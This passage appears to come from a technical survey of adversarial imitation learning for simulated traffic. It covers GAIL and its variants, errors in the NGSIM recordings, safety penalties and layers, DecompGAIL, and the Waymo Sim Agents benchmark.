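- Speeders went fast but kept long gaps.
- Tailgaters went slowly but followed closely.

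The researchers trained a GAIL policy on 960 five-second demonstrations and tested it on 30-second drives. It reproduced the differences between four driving styles for about ten seconds, then drifted toward an average driver. The researchers suggest it kept the right style at first because training discouraged it from changing its starting speed. They attribute the later drift to accumulating errors and to GAIL's tendency to favor common behavior. But a policy that favored common behavior might settle on one of the four styles instead of blending them, and the test's measurements of speed and position errors are not enough to tell which happened.

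Burn-InfoGAIL infers a driver's style from a short recording, then gives that style as an extra input to the policy that takes over the driver's car. It had the lowest error over the 30-second drives, but it learned the styles from programs rather than people.

Averaging out the differences between drivers can change the traffic as a whole. Punzo (*Exploring the impact of microscopic features of traffic on macroscopic patterns*, 2014) simulated Interstate 80 with IDM and MOBIL drivers whose settings were fitted to individual recorded cars. When he instead drew each setting independently from a bell curve, the drivers' behavior averaged out and congestion no longer spread along the road. His drivers followed hand-written rules, but a learned policy that makes everyone an average driver could have the same effect.

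### Measurement errors in the recordings

The NGSIM cameras filmed each freeway at an angle from the top of a nearby building, and software tracked the cars from one camera's view to the next. Small position errors become very large when a program uses the positions to calculate acceleration. Treiber and Kesting (2013), in *Microscopic Calibration and Validation of Car-Following Models*, use the formula

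$$a_i=\frac{x_{i+1}-2x_i+x_{i-1}}{(\Delta t)^2},$$

where *x* is the car's position and Δ*t* is the time between frames. One pixel of the corrected I-80 video covers about 15 cm. If the software misplaces a car by one pixel in a single frame, the calculated acceleration in that frame is wrong by 30 m/s², about three times the acceleration of gravity.

Treiber and Kesting also found negative speeds, negative gaps, and cars that suddenly jumped forward, backward or sideways. Across the NGSIM datasets, Punzo reports physically impossible spacing in 4.0% to 12.4% of the pairs in which one car follows another. In his charts of unprocessed data from one I-80 recording, about 7% of the accelerations are below −5 m/s² and 13% are above 3 m/s². For 7% of the vehicles, the smallest distance to the vehicle ahead is negative, as though the two had overlapped.

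Coifman and Li (2022) also checked the data against the original video in *A New Method for Validating and Generating Vehicle Trajectories*. They found that the recorded position of one truck was off by up to 7.3 m, and the sideways position of a car changing lanes by up to 1 m. Recorded speeds often stayed constant and then jumped, so the acceleration was mostly zero, with large spikes. Drivers in slow traffic change speed much more smoothly.

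Some errors in the NGSIM data occur at the same places for every car. Most of the I-80 cameras' views overlapped slightly, but NGSIM's researchers believed that each view began where the previous one ended. Their software therefore counted the overlap twice, which made cars appear to speed up as they crossed it. Coifman and Li (2024), in *Partial trajectory method to align and validate successive video cameras*, found the resulting peaks in speed and acceleration near most of the camera boundaries. They tracked the cars again by hand in one of the three I-80 recordings, which removed the peaks and increased the number of vehicles by 23%.

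Researchers disagree about how far the existing data can be repaired. Montanino and Punzo, in *Making NGSIM data usable for studies on traffic flow theory*, remove impossible accelerations and reconstruct the missing parts of each path before smoothing the rest. But Coifman and Li (2017), in *A critical evaluation of the Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM) vehicle trajectory dataset*, conclude that the errors are beyond what cleaning the reported data could correct. *Spatial-Temporal Map Vehicle Trajectory Detection Using Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (2022) also found problems at almost every shockwave, the moving edge of a traffic jam where drivers brake or speed up. These are some of the most important moments for a driver model to learn from.

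### What a discriminator would learn from the errors

A discriminator is trained to classify every recorded pair of state and action as human, including those with recording errors. With unprocessed data, it could learn that zero acceleration interrupted by violent spikes is typical of people, and the policy would then receive rewards for jerky driving. If the simulator prevented the policy from copying the spikes, the discriminator could use them to identify the recordings, and its scores would become less useful for improving the driving.

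Kuefler and colleagues smoothed the data using the bicycle model, so they probably removed the most absurd movements, such as sideways jumps. Slower errors can survive because they look like ordinary driving. For example, two of the I-80 cameras overlapped by 2.1 m. If smoothing spreads those extra meters over two seconds, the car appears to travel about 1 m/s too fast and then slow down again. The policy doesn't receive its position along the freeway, so it can't link this change to a camera boundary. To match the data, it would have to speed up and slow down occasionally for no visible reason.

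False collisions could be more harmful. A bicycle model describes one car at a time, so it doesn't prevent two smoothed paths from overlapping. Suppose false overlaps appear in one in every 1,000 recorded steps, and the policy causes real crashes just as often. If the states look alike, the best discriminator gives the crashes a score of 0.5, and the reward under GAIL's original formula is 0.69. Without the false overlaps, both the score and the reward would be close to zero.

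No one has shown how much these errors affected the 2017 policy or PS-GAIL. Punzo found that errors in the I-80 data had little effect on the IDM's fitted settings but did affect MOBIL's lane-changing settings. Montanino and Punzo (2015), in *Trajectory data reconstruction and simulation-based validation against macroscopic traffic patterns*, also attribute the effect on simulated traffic mainly to lane changing. But Treiber and Kesting report that errors significantly change the fitted settings of car-following models, especially less robust models. A neural network has far more adjustable parameters than the IDM, so it can probably learn more of the noise.

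Recent work suggests that this is still a problem. *Lane-Aware Graph Attention Network for Multi-Vehicle Trajectory Prediction in Expressway Merge Zones* (2026) deliberately used unfiltered NGSIM data to train a network that predicts vehicle paths. The network's one-second predictions were off by 17.4 m on average, which the paper attributes partly to corrupted car-following records. It also cites an earlier finding that models trained on NGSIM work poorly on other datasets because they learn NGSIM's measurement errors.

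### Which faults the data can explain

Bad data could exaggerate the shortage of hard brakes more easily than the other faults. Errors that remain after smoothing can make recorded drivers appear to brake harder than they did, so a policy with fewer hard brakes might be closer to real people than the comparison suggests. Lane position is also uncertain, because Coifman and Li found a 1 m sideways error in the data, twice the 0.5 m offset in the 2017 results.

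The recordings are a less likely cause of the wobble, since the policy changed direction more often than the drivers in its own training data. Crashes also persist with better recordings. Krajewski, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *The highD Dataset*, reduced the position error in their drone recordings to about one pixel, or 10 cm. The GAIL policy in the 2020 comparison used these recordings and still collided. The adversarially trained drivers in the Bosch study, which also used drone data, collided too.

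Even accurate recordings may be too short for a model to learn a lasting driving style. The highD cameras covered about 420 m of road, and half the vehicles were in view for less than 13.6 seconds, so the recordings contain little evidence of how consistently one person drives over a whole minute.

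## How much of the safe driving has to be specified by hand?

Better recordings did not stop learned drivers from crashing, so several groups added explicit safety rules. A few simple penalties made a policy that drives 100 cars both safer and more humanlike. The Bosch study added a collision penalty to a much better driver and cut its crashes by more than half, but the driver then left the road almost four times as often and matched human speeds and accelerations less well. Even plain GAIL depends on hand-written rules, because its designers decide which events end a run and whether a run that ends early loses reward.

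### Penalties for three kinds of bad driving

Kuefler and colleagues chose GAIL to avoid writing a reward by hand, but they also suggested combining the learned reward with a hand-written one, for instance to penalize their policy's wobbly steering. Bhattacharyya and colleagues developed this idea in 2019 as reward augmented imitation learning (RAIL). They explain in their 2020 overview that they did so because GAIL is a general method with no easy way to add knowledge about driving.

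RAIL keeps the shared policy and Wasserstein critic of PS-GAIL and adds one term to the objective:

$$\min_{\theta}\max_{\psi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\text{human}}\big[D_\psi(s,a)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\pi_\theta}\big[D_\psi(s,a)\big]+r\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\mathbf 1_U(s,a)\big].$$

*U* is the set of state-action pairs that the designers want to prevent. The function **1**ᵤ equals one on *U* and zero elsewhere, and *r* is the size of the penalty. The new term does not contain the critic's parameters ψ, so the critic still learns only to distinguish human from simulated driving. The policy's reward is the critic's score minus any penalty.

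In the binary version, a car receives a penalty of *R* at every step in which it touches another vehicle or is at least 0.1 m beyond the road edge. The penalty for braking at 3 m/s² or harder is *R*/2. If a car does several of these things at once, only the largest penalty applies. In the smooth version, the off-road penalty begins when the car comes within 0.5 m of the edge and rises steadily to *R*, and the braking penalty rises from zero at 2 m/s² to *R*/2 at 3 m/s². A car drifting toward the shoulder therefore loses reward before it leaves the road, which gives the policy an earlier signal to steer back.

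Bhattacharyya and colleagues searched values of *R* from 0 to 5,000 and chose 2,000 for the binary version and 1,000 for the smooth one. These numbers have no meaning outside the experiment, because a critic's score has no natural scale. The designers decided that a hard brake is half as bad as a crash, but they had to find by trial how heavily to weigh either one against looking human.

Even that ranking holds only for a single step. Ignoring discounting, one second of hard braking lasts ten steps and adds up to a penalty of 5*R*, while one step in contact with another car has a penalty of *R*. If a crash ended the run, as it did in the 2017 experiments, the policy could reduce its total penalty by crashing instead of braking. If the run continued, cars that stayed in contact would be penalized at every step. The RAIL paper does not state which applied. The collision penalty is also the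 same regardless of fault, so a car hit from behind is penalized as much as the car that hit it.

### What the penalties changed

The researchers trained on the first 15 minutes of a 45-minute set of recordings from US Highway 101 and tested on the other 30, so the test used different traffic on the same road. As in the PS-GAIL experiments, the policy drove 100 cars for up to 20 seconds. For each setting they trained three policies and kept the one that did best in 10,000 runs on the training data.

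Both versions of RAIL crashed, left the road and braked hard less often than PS-GAIL. This shows that the penalties worked, but it is weak evidence of realism, because a policy can reduce a penalized behavior without driving any more like a person.

The measures that carried no penalty are better evidence. RAIL was closer to the recordings than PS-GAIL in lane changes per car, time gaps and distribution of speeds. Its cars also stayed closer to the recorded drivers in speed, position and place within the lane throughout the run, and the smooth version did better on these than the binary one. The paper reports these results in charts without exact values, so the size of the gains is uncertain.

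These measures still depend partly on the penalties. A crash blocks a lane and slows the cars behind it, so preventing crashes can bring speeds closer to normal without improving how any one car follows another. A penalty on hard braking also encourages longer gaps, which improves the match with human drivers if the gaps were too short but worsens it if they were already too long. The paper also does not report which measures were used to choose the best value of *R*. If they included lane changes and time gaps, the researchers partly tuned the penalties to match the properties that were supposed to emerge on their own.

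### Forbidden behavior cannot be imitated

Bhattacharyya and colleagues also proved that penalties do not stop training from converging, at least in an idealized setting. The theorem replaces the penalty with an outright ban and assumes that the networks can represent any function, that the critic reaches its optimum in every round, and that every policy update brings an improvement. Training then approaches the solution of

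$$\min_{\rho_\pi}\sum_{s,a}\big(\rho_{\text{human}}(s,a)-\rho_\pi(s,a)\big)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \rho_\pi(s,a)=0\ \text{ for all }(s,a)\in U,$$

together with the requirement that all cars share one policy, which produces the averaging described earlier.

The proof uses the fact that the set of allowed occupancy measures is convex. If two occupancy measures both give zero weight to the forbidden pairs, any mixture of them does too. The set therefore has no gaps or isolated regions where training could get stuck, whatever behavior the designers put in *U*.

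Training can converge to a policy that does not drive like a human. The paper describes a truncation effect, in which the policy can match the recordings only outside *U* and so can never reproduce human behavior inside it. Suppose people in some situation hold their speed 80% of the time, brake gently 18% and brake hard 2%. If hard braking is forbidden, and we ignore the effect on later situations, the closest policy holds its speed 81% of the time and brakes gently 19%. Minimizing the squared distance splits the missing 2% equally between the two remaining actions, even though gentle braking is a much better substitute for hard braking than not braking.

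The researchers argue that this rarely matters because human drivers normally obey the constraints, such as staying on the road. The argument is reasonable for leaving the road and crashing, which people do very rarely, but it fails for hard braking. Drivers in the NGSIM recordings braked harder than 3 m/s² more often than the 2017 GAIL policy did. Measurement errors may have inflated the number of hard-braking events in the recordings, but people certainly make emergency stops. MOBIL, the standard lane-changing rule, allows a driver to cut in when the car behind will have to brake at almost 4 m/s².

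A ban on hard braking would also change driving in calm traffic. From 25 m/s, a car that never brakes harder than 3 m/s² needs 104 m to stop. If the car ahead brakes at 5 m/s² and stops in 62.5 m, the follower needs a gap of about 42 m to avoid hitting it, even if it reacts instantly. Many people follow one second behind, which is 25 m at this speed. A policy that had to avoid both hard braking and crashes would have to keep away from such drivers or leave much more space than they do.

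RAIL's actual penalties are finite, so the policy can still brake hard when the alternative would reduce its reward more. The penalties improved realism, even though the theory suggests they should reduce it. This is probably because PS-GAIL braked hard far too often, so lowering the rate brought it closer to the human rate. The same penalty would probably have made the 2017 policy less realistic, because it already braked hard too rarely.

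### The rules already inside plain GAIL

Kuefler and colleagues did not write a penalty for crashing, but they included flags for crashing, going off-road and reversing among the inputs, which provide similar guidance. Runs also end at a crash, and because every earlier step earns a positive reward, this acts as a bonus for survival.

The survival bonus can outweigh imitation. Under the 2017 formula, ignoring discounting, a car that drives for all 100 steps with a discriminator score of 0.4 receives a total reward of about 51, while a car that looks more human, with a score of 0.5, but crashes after 40 steps receives about 28. The second car would need an average score of about 0.72 before its crash to match the first.

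Kostrikov and colleagues traced this bias to the fact that the end of a run implicitly counts as zero. Whether ending early is attractive then depends on the sign of the ordinary rewards. The two cars above show how much this matters:

| Reward formula | 100 steps at *D* = 0.4 | Crash after 40 steps at *D* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − *D*) | 51 | 28 |
| log *D* | −92 | −28 |
| log *D* − log(1 − *D*) | −41 | 0 |

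All three formulas give more reward for a higher score, but only the first favors the car that does not crash. Under the other two, crashing spares the second car the negative rewards it might have collected later. Kostrikov and colleagues observed that, under the third formula, policies often learn to cut episodes short instead of imitating. This can happen early in training, when the discriminator easily recognizes the policy and most rewards are negative.

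The positive formula fails in the opposite way when a good driver should finish quickly. Kostrikov and colleagues give the example of a demonstrator who goes from a first state to a second and then to a goal, where the run ends. A policy can instead go back from the second state to the first and repeat the first step before finishing. Even if the discriminator gives no reward for the backward step, the detour earns about 2.44 with natural logarithms and a discount factor of 0.99, compared with 1.78 for the direct route. On a freeway, if the run ended when the car took its exit, a policy could similarly earn more reward by delaying the exit.

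The proposed remedy is to learn a reward for the end of a run. The model could then learn from freeway recordings to avoid crashing, since the recorded drivers almost never crash. The designers would still have to decide which events end a run.

The bias may also help explain why RAIL improved on PS-GAIL. PS-GAIL may have lost the incentive to avoid crashes by rescaling its rewards, and RAIL's explicit penalties could have replaced that incentive, but nobody has tested this.

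### When a penalty makes driving less realistic

Bitzer and colleagues tested a collision penalty on simulated drivers that already crashed far less than PS-GAIL. The penalty is a differentiable loss, so its gradients pass through the simulator as they do in MGAIL. The table shows how the penalty changed the averages over five training runs, with the policy controlling every car. The divergences are again multiplied by 100.

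| Training method | Collisions | Off-road | Position error | Speed divergence | Acceleration divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic closed-loop | 0.51% → 0.39% | 0.68% → 2.52% | 1.25 → 3.57 m | 0.20 → 3.24 | 1.05 → 2.50 |
| MGAIL with deterministic (Gaussian) | 0.39% → 0.17% | 0.59% → 2.28% | 0.93 → 1.47 m | 0.08 → 0.23 | 0.86 → 2.35 |
| MGAIL with deterministic (mixture) | 0.35% → 0.17% | 0.36% → 1.49% | 1.00 → 1.48 m | 0.11 → 0.26 | 1.03 → 1.86 |

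For the second method, the penalty kept 0.22% of cars from colliding but raised the share of time spent outside the highway lanes by 1.69 percentage points. If every car drove for the full ten seconds, that is about 77 extra seconds off the road for each car kept from colliding. Swerving onto the shoulder is an easy way to avoid another vehicle, and the new loss penalized only collisions. RAIL had prevented this by penalizing leaving the road as heavily as crashing, but its designers had to foresee the problem.

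The result also shows how far practice can depart from the convergence theorem. Recorded drivers hardly ever crash, so in theory a penalty for collisions should not have reduced realism. But real networks have limited capacity and training time, and a strong push away from other cars can disturb behavior that had been accurate. Bitzer and colleagues found that adversarial training limited this loss of realism. With the collision penalty, the MGAIL drivers stayed much closer to human positions and speeds than the driver trained by the deterministic method alone, and somewhat closer to human accelerations. However, the deterministic driver's results varied greatly between runs, and its small fall in collisions could be due to chance.

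The penalty's side effects also depended on the traffic used in training. When the deterministic method trained one car among replayed ones, the penalty cut off-road driving from 1.46% to 0.75% but tripled the divergence in acceleration. The penalty nearly doubled the collision rate of the Gaussian MGAIL driver trained the same way.

Outside highways, the evidence is more mixed. In *Learning Human-like Driving Policies from Real Interactive Driving Scenes*, Koeberle, Sabatini and colleagues trained GAIL drivers at a merge, a roundabout and an intersection. They used the balanced formula log *D* − log(1 − *D*) to reduce the survival bias. In one version, they also added a two-point penalty for collisions and a small bonus for moving forward, which discouraged the driver from avoiding collisions by standing still. In 15-second tests among replayed cars, these additions reduced collisions at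 the merge from 30% of scenes to 10%, but the average position error rose from 6.67 m to 7.50 m. At the roundabout, the error fell from 5.98 m to 5.13 m, but collisions fell only from 41% to 37%. At the intersection, collisions fell from 28% to 26%, and the position error barely changed. Each location had only 128 test scenes, so the reductions in collisions at the roundabout and intersection could easily be chance.

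In *Exploring the trade off between human driving imitation and safety*, the same group (Koeberle, Sabatini and colleagues, 2022) compared several imitation and reinforcement learning methods on interactive scenes. They conclude that there is a trade-off between imitation and safety, but also report that their own algorithm, MOPPO, which treats the two as separate objectives, improved both together.

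These findings are compatible, because a driver faces a trade-off between goals only when it already performs about as well as its training method allows. PS-GAIL crashed far more often than human drivers do, so reducing its crashes made it both safer and more humanlike. The Bosch drivers had much less room for improvement, and emphasizing one goal more strongly made them worse at others.

### Safety built into the driver

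A penalty makes crashes less rewarding but can't guarantee that the policy will avoid them. Geiger and Straehle (2022), in *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning*, instead put a safety layer between the policy and the car. At each step, the system does the following:

1. The learned policy proposes an acceleration along the road and another across it.
2. The program divides the possible actions into boxes and checks which are safe. An action counts as safe if the car could still escape afterward by an emergency brake or an evasive maneuver, whatever the other cars did within their physical limits.
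3. If the proposal lies in a safe box, the car carries it out. Otherwise, the layer moves the proposal to the nearest safe box.

The program also stores the latest escape maneuver and uses it if no safe box remains. It can't check every action in a box, so it checks the center and relies on a limit on how fast the safety margin can change as the action changes. If the margin at the center is 1 m and changes by at most 2 m per unit of action, every action within half a unit of the center is also safe.

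Geiger and Straehle recommend training the policy with the layer in place, because a layer added afterward can push the car into situations that the policy never encountered in training. In their example, the layer diverts a car to the side strip to avoid danger, and the car stays there because the policy never learned to return. They proved that the worst-case imitation error grows with the square of the drive's length if the layer is added after training, but only linearly if the layer is present during training.

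The tests used about 1,500 recorded drives from a straight section of road in the German highD dataset. The learned driver controlled one car, and the others followed their recordings. Each method used either a Gaussian policy, which represents actions with a single bell curve, or a normalizing flow, a network that can represent more complicated distributions. Position error is averaged over four seconds.

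| Driver | Position error, Gaussian | Position error, flow | Runs with a crash or off-road driving, Gaussian | Same, flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 0.47 m | 0.44 m | 13% | 11% |
| RAIL | 0.48 m | 0.53 m | 22% | 11% |
| Safety layer added after training | 0.60 m | 0.59 m | 0% | 0% |
| Safety layer in training and use | 0.59–0.60 m | 0.57–0.58 m | 0% | 0% |

The layer eliminated every crash but increased position error by about 13 cm. Training with the layer helped only slightly, so the large difference allowed by the theory did not appear on this simple road. The test also favored the layer, because the researchers removed other vehicles once they were behind the learned car and discarded scenes that began in an unsafe state.

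Penalties alone may not be enough to make driving safe. Even with penalties, RAIL crashed or left the road at least as often as plain GAIL, and more often with a Gaussian policy. Geiger and Straehle suggest that the small dataset may be partly responsible.

Planning for the worst case can also make a driver too cautious. A car 1.5 m away in the next lane that could accelerate sideways at 2 m/s² could close the gap in about 1.2 seconds, yet people often overtake at such distances because they expect the other driver to stay in lane. Geiger and Straehle acknowledge that human drivers often balance risk and progress surprisingly well, and that tighter assumptions about other cars would make the layer less cautious.

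Another option is to let the network choose the settings of hand-written rules. In *Combining Model-Based Controllers and Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning for Traffic Simulation*, Chen, Ji and colleagues trained a shared policy with adversarial rewards and penalties. The policy outputs six settings for the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), such as the desired speed and time gap, and three for a steering controller, including the target lane, rather than an acceleration or a steering angle. It updates these settings as traffic changes, so a driver can follow closely at one moment and leave a larger gap at another.

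The researchers compared this hybrid with RAIL and three versions of the IDM in 40 highD scenes, half of which involved lane changes. The fitted versions took their settings from the recordings but kept them fixed during a drive.

| Driver | Collision rate | Off-road rate |
|---|---|---|
| IDM with standard settings | 1.3% | 0% |
| Hybrid | 2.3% | 0% |
| IDM fitted with a particle filter | 2.6% | 0% |
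| RAIL | 4.9% | 17.4% |
| IDM fitted by least squares | 7.1% | 0% |

The steering controller kept every driver that used it on the road. Collisions depended much more on the settings. One version of the IDM fitted to human driving crashed more often than RAIL, even though its formula is designed to prevent collisions. The standard settings were safest because they leave generous gaps, as Chen and colleagues point out. The hybrid gave up some of that margin to drive more like people. It matched recorded speeds better than any other driver and its position error was similar to RAIL's, but it crashed more often than the standard IDM.

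*LitSim* (Xin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead reduces the learned driver's role. The simulator replays the recording until it predicts that two cars will collide. A policy trained with adversarial rewards and collision penalties then takes over the affected car, and replay resumes once the conflict is over. This limits unrealistic driving to short interventions, but it depends on predicting conflicts correctly. Xin and colleagues warn that a simulator that filters out every path leading to a collision may remove crashes that real drivers could not have avoided. Geiger and Straehle see the same risk in their own constraints when the recorded drivers were unsafe, although they note that pure imitation can crash far more often than people do.

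## Why does training become unstable in dense traffic, and what do newer methods do about it?

Adversarial training deteriorates when many learned drivers share a road. Penalties and safety layers can make a shared policy crash less, but Guo and colleagues, who presented DecompGAIL at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, trace the underlying problem to the discriminator, which can give a well-driven car a low score because the cars around it are driving badly. They replace its single score with separate scores for how the car follows the road and how it behaves toward each neighbor. With this change, adversarial training improved a cloned driver that ordinary PS-GAIL had made worse. However, several methods without a discriminator score almost as well on the main public benchmark, and the benchmark has serious faults.

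### A good driver among bad ones

Suppose a simulated car keeps its lane and its distance while two of its neighbors, driven by the same policy, collide with each other. The discriminator scores the car based on the car's observation, which includes those neighbors. Human recordings almost never contain such a collision, so the discriminator learns to classify the whole observation as simulated. If the score falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the car's reward falls from 0.69 to 0.11, even though the car didn't cause the collision.

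Guo and colleagues call this irrelevant interaction misguidance. Reinforcement learning attributes a car's reward to the car's own recent actions, so if the car happened to brake gently just before its neighbors collided, the update makes gentle braking less likely. In the next batch, a similar collision may follow some other harmless action. The policy's estimate of expected reward can cancel the noise that is predictable from the current traffic, but not the noise from the neighbors' later random actions.

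To show where the noise comes from, the researchers split the discriminator's signal into four parts:

$$D=\underbrace{\phi_1(\text{car},\text{map})}_{\text{car and road}}+\underbrace{\sum_{j}\phi_2(\text{car},\text{neighbor }j)}_{\text{car and each neighbor}}+\underbrace{\phi_3(\text{neighbors},\text{map})}_{\text{neighbors alone}}+\underbrace{\phi_4(\text{car},\text{neighbors},\text{map})}_{\text{larger combinations}}.$$

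The split is conceptual, since an ordinary discriminator mixes all four parts in one network. The car's driver largely controls φ₁, shares control of φ₂, and has little influence on φ₃, which covers how the neighbors follow the road and treat each other.

With *n* neighbors, the scored car belongs to *n* pairs, and the neighbors form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs among themselves, a number that grows roughly with the square of *n*. The last column of the table is based on the illustrative assumption that each pair of neighbors independently has a 1% chance of looking unrealistic at a given moment.

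| Neighbors | Pairs that include the car | Pairs of neighbors | Chance that at least one pair of neighbors looks unrealistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 10% |
| 10 | 10 | 45 | 36% |
| 30 | 30 | 435 | 99% |

In the densest case, an ideal driver would almost always have something nearby that marks the scene as simulated.

The diagnosis may apply less to the original PS-GAIL. Its critic received data on only the nearest vehicle along each of 20 beams, plus some details of the vehicle ahead, so it had limited information about how neighboring vehicles interacted. The version that Guo and colleagues tested combines the movements of many neighbors up to 60 m away.

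### Earlier ways to keep training stable

Some earlier methods shortened the simulated drives so that the cars had less time to make mistakes. Horizon GAIL, which *Learning from Demonstration in the Wild* (2018) introduced for a busy intersection, starts each drive from a recorded situation and limits how many steps the policy controls. With a limit of one step, the method resembles behavioral cloning, and with no limit it is ordinary GAIL. The limit rises slowly during training. When a drive reaches the limit, a second network estimates the reward the policy would have collected afterward, so the cutoff isn't treated as the end of the drive.

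The short drives also help the discriminator. Early in training, every observation is close to a recorded one, so the discriminator has to learn finer differences than whether cars have crashed. The researchers found the method critical for reproducing natural behavior at their intersection. But the protection is temporary, because by the end of training the policy controls full drives again, and the cars around it have time to start driving unrealistically.

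Waymo's Symphony limits the discriminator's influence differently, by using its score only to choose which simulated runs to keep. A misleading score can still lead to a good run being discarded, but it probably does less damage than in GAIL because the policy learns from the remaining runs through a cloning loss and never receives the score as a reward.

### Separate scores for the road and each neighbor

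DecompGAIL keeps the first two parts of the split and removes the other two by restricting what the discriminator receives. One small network takes the car's past movements and the nearby map, and outputs a scene score *S*. Another takes the past movements of the car and one neighbor, plus their relative position, and outputs an interaction score *I*ⱼ. No network receives two neighbors at once, so none can detect a collision between them.

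The car's reward combines the scores using GAIL's original formula:

$$r=-\log(1-S)-\sum_{j}w_j\log(1-I_j),\qquad w_j=\alpha\,e^{-d_j/\beta},$$

where *d*ⱼ is the distance to neighbor *j*. The researchers chose α = 10 and β = 2.5. If distances are in meters, a neighbor 5 m away has a weight of 1.35, slightly more than the road, and one 10 m away has a weight of 0.18. At 25 m the weight is only 0.0005. These settings suit slow city traffic, but on a freeway they would nearly ignore a car one second ahead at 25 m/s.

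The separation is incomplete because each interaction score still depends on the neighbor's past movements. A neighbor that swerves wildly can therefore lower the score of a car that reacts well. The weights limit this effect to nearby cars.

A policy that maximizes only its own reward might also raise its score in ways that lower a neighbor's, for example by forcing the neighbor to brake. So the researchers add a share of each neighbor's reward to the car's own, again with a weight that falls with distance. This brings back some of the noise that the split removed, because a neighbor's reward depends on its interactions with other cars. The weights are a tenth of those in the formula above, and the researchers found that making them large or nearly uniform slightly reduced realism.

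DecompGAIL starts from SMART, a cloned model that chooses each car's next movement from a fixed set of typical half-second movements, called motion tokens. An eight-second drive is a sequence of 16 tokens per car. SMART assigns each token a probability based on the map and everyone's past movements. Cloning took about 44 hours on eight data-center graphics processors, and adversarial training took another ten. The researchers kept a cloning loss during adversarial training to steady it.

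### How the Waymo score works

The researchers tested the method on the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) introduced in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* as the first public contest for realistic simulated traffic. A model receives one second of recorded traffic and a map. According to Waymo's *Sim Agents* page, it must then produce 32 different versions of the next eight seconds, controlling every car, pedestrian and cyclist. Only one version really happened, so Waymo measures how probable that version is according to the 32 simulated ones.

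The calculation uses ten measures, such as speed and distance to the nearest road user. For each road user *a* and measure *d*, the program makes a histogram of the simulated values from all 32 runs and all time steps, then looks up the share *P* of values in the bin that contains each recorded value. The realism meta-metric is

$$\text{score}=\sum_{d}w_d\Big[\prod_{(a,t)\in V}P_{d,a}\big(k^{*}_{d,a,t}\big)\Big]^{1/|V|},$$

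where *k*\* is the bin of the recorded value at time *t*, and *V* is the set of road users and moments that count. The product and root form a geometric mean, which falls sharply if the simulation makes something that really happened look nearly impossible.

*Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Pei, Shi and Shen, 2025) lists the weights for 2025. Colliding and leaving the road each have a weight of 0.25. Distance to the nearest road user and time to collision each have 0.10. Speed, acceleration, turn rate, change in turn rate, distance to the road edge, and running red lights each have 0.05.

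Even a perfect copy of the recording scores less than 1. If a car pulling away from a traffic light spends equal time in each of ten speed bins, 32 exact copies still give each recorded speed a probability of only 0.1. In *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026), the recorded traffic scores 0.833, and a model that keeps every road user at constant velocity scores 0.399. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (Liang, 2025) reports a score of 0.653 for SUMO, a simulator with hand-written rules and fewer than 100 adjustable parameters.

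### What the split achieved

Guo and colleagues first tested whether instability grows with the number of neighbors by training PS-GAIL with a discriminator that received the nearest 5 neighbors, the nearest 10, or all of them within 60 m. With more neighbors, the discriminator's scores for the simulated cars fell and varied more, and the traffic became less realistic. DecompGAIL received all the neighbors, yet its scores varied little and stayed near the ideal value of 0.5, and its traffic became steadily more realistic during training.

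This pattern fits the diagnosis but has another possible explanation. A discriminator with more inputs has more ways to recognize simulated traffic, even if those inputs don't describe interactions between neighbors, and GAIL trains poorly when the discriminator becomes too good. Results with gradient penalties, which keep the discriminator's score from changing too sharply, suggest that an overly good discriminator is also part of the problem. The best penalty raised PS-GAIL's meta-metric from 0.7674 to 0.7776, closing almost half the gap to DecompGAIL's 0.7889. Every penalty lowered DecompGAIL's meta-metric. The researchers attribute this to collisions and road edges, where a tiny change in position should change the discriminator's score abruptly.

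The next table shows the effect of removing or changing parts of the method, tested on 880 validation scenes. The collision measure is roughly how often the simulated and recorded cars agree on whether a collision occurs.

| Version | Meta-metric | Collision measure |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned SMART, before adversarial training | 0.7836 | 0.9667 |
| DecompGAIL without the scene score | 0.7801 | 0.9794 |
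| DecompGAIL without the interaction scores | 0.7772 | 0.9573 |
| DecompGAIL with equal weights for all neighbors' interaction scores | 0.7819 | 0.9635 |
| DecompGAIL without a share of neighbors' rewards | 0.7871 | 0.9788 |
| Full DecompGAIL | 0.7889 | 0.9837 |

PS-GAIL scored 0.7674, lower than the cloned policy it started from, so ordinary adversarial training made the policy worse. Full DecompGAIL raised the cloned policy's score by 0.0053. About 0.004 of that came from the collision measure, where disagreement with the recordings fell from 3.3% to 1.6%.

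Splitting the discriminator was not enough by itself. When DecompGAIL weighted all neighbors equally, it scored slightly below the cloned policy, even though its discriminator still couldn't detect collisions between neighbors. Distant cars may still have added noise, since a car's actions have little to do with a neighbor 50 m away. The weights therefore seem to matter as much as removing φ₃.

The smaller differences in the table could be due to chance. *RLFTSim* (Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues, 2026) reports a standard error of about 0.0003 for similar models on the full validation set of some 44,000 scenes. With 880 scenes, the error would be about seven times as large, or 0.002. Comparing models on the same scenes cancels some of this error, so the gain over cloning is probably real, but the 0.0018 benefit of sharing neighbors' rewards is doubtful.

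### Training without a discriminator

Other methods start from the same cloned SMART model and improve it without adversarial training. The simplest is closed-loop supervised fine-tuning with CAT-K ("closest among top *K*"). At each step, the simulator takes the model's *K* most probable tokens and carries out the one that brings the car closest to its recorded next position. The car therefore drifts a little from the recorded path, as it would in use, but never far. Training then teaches the model to choose the token that leads back toward that path.

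CAT-K thus supplies the corrections that DAgger would need a human expert to give. It derives them from the recorded positions, as the deterministic closed-loop training in the Bosch study does. Guo and colleagues object that the practice drives stay tied to the recordings, so the model still meets unfamiliar situations when it drives freely. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) add in *ForSim* that following a single path per scene makes it hard to learn the variety of real traffic. If the recorded driver turned left at a junction, CAT-K never practices the right turn that another driver might have made.

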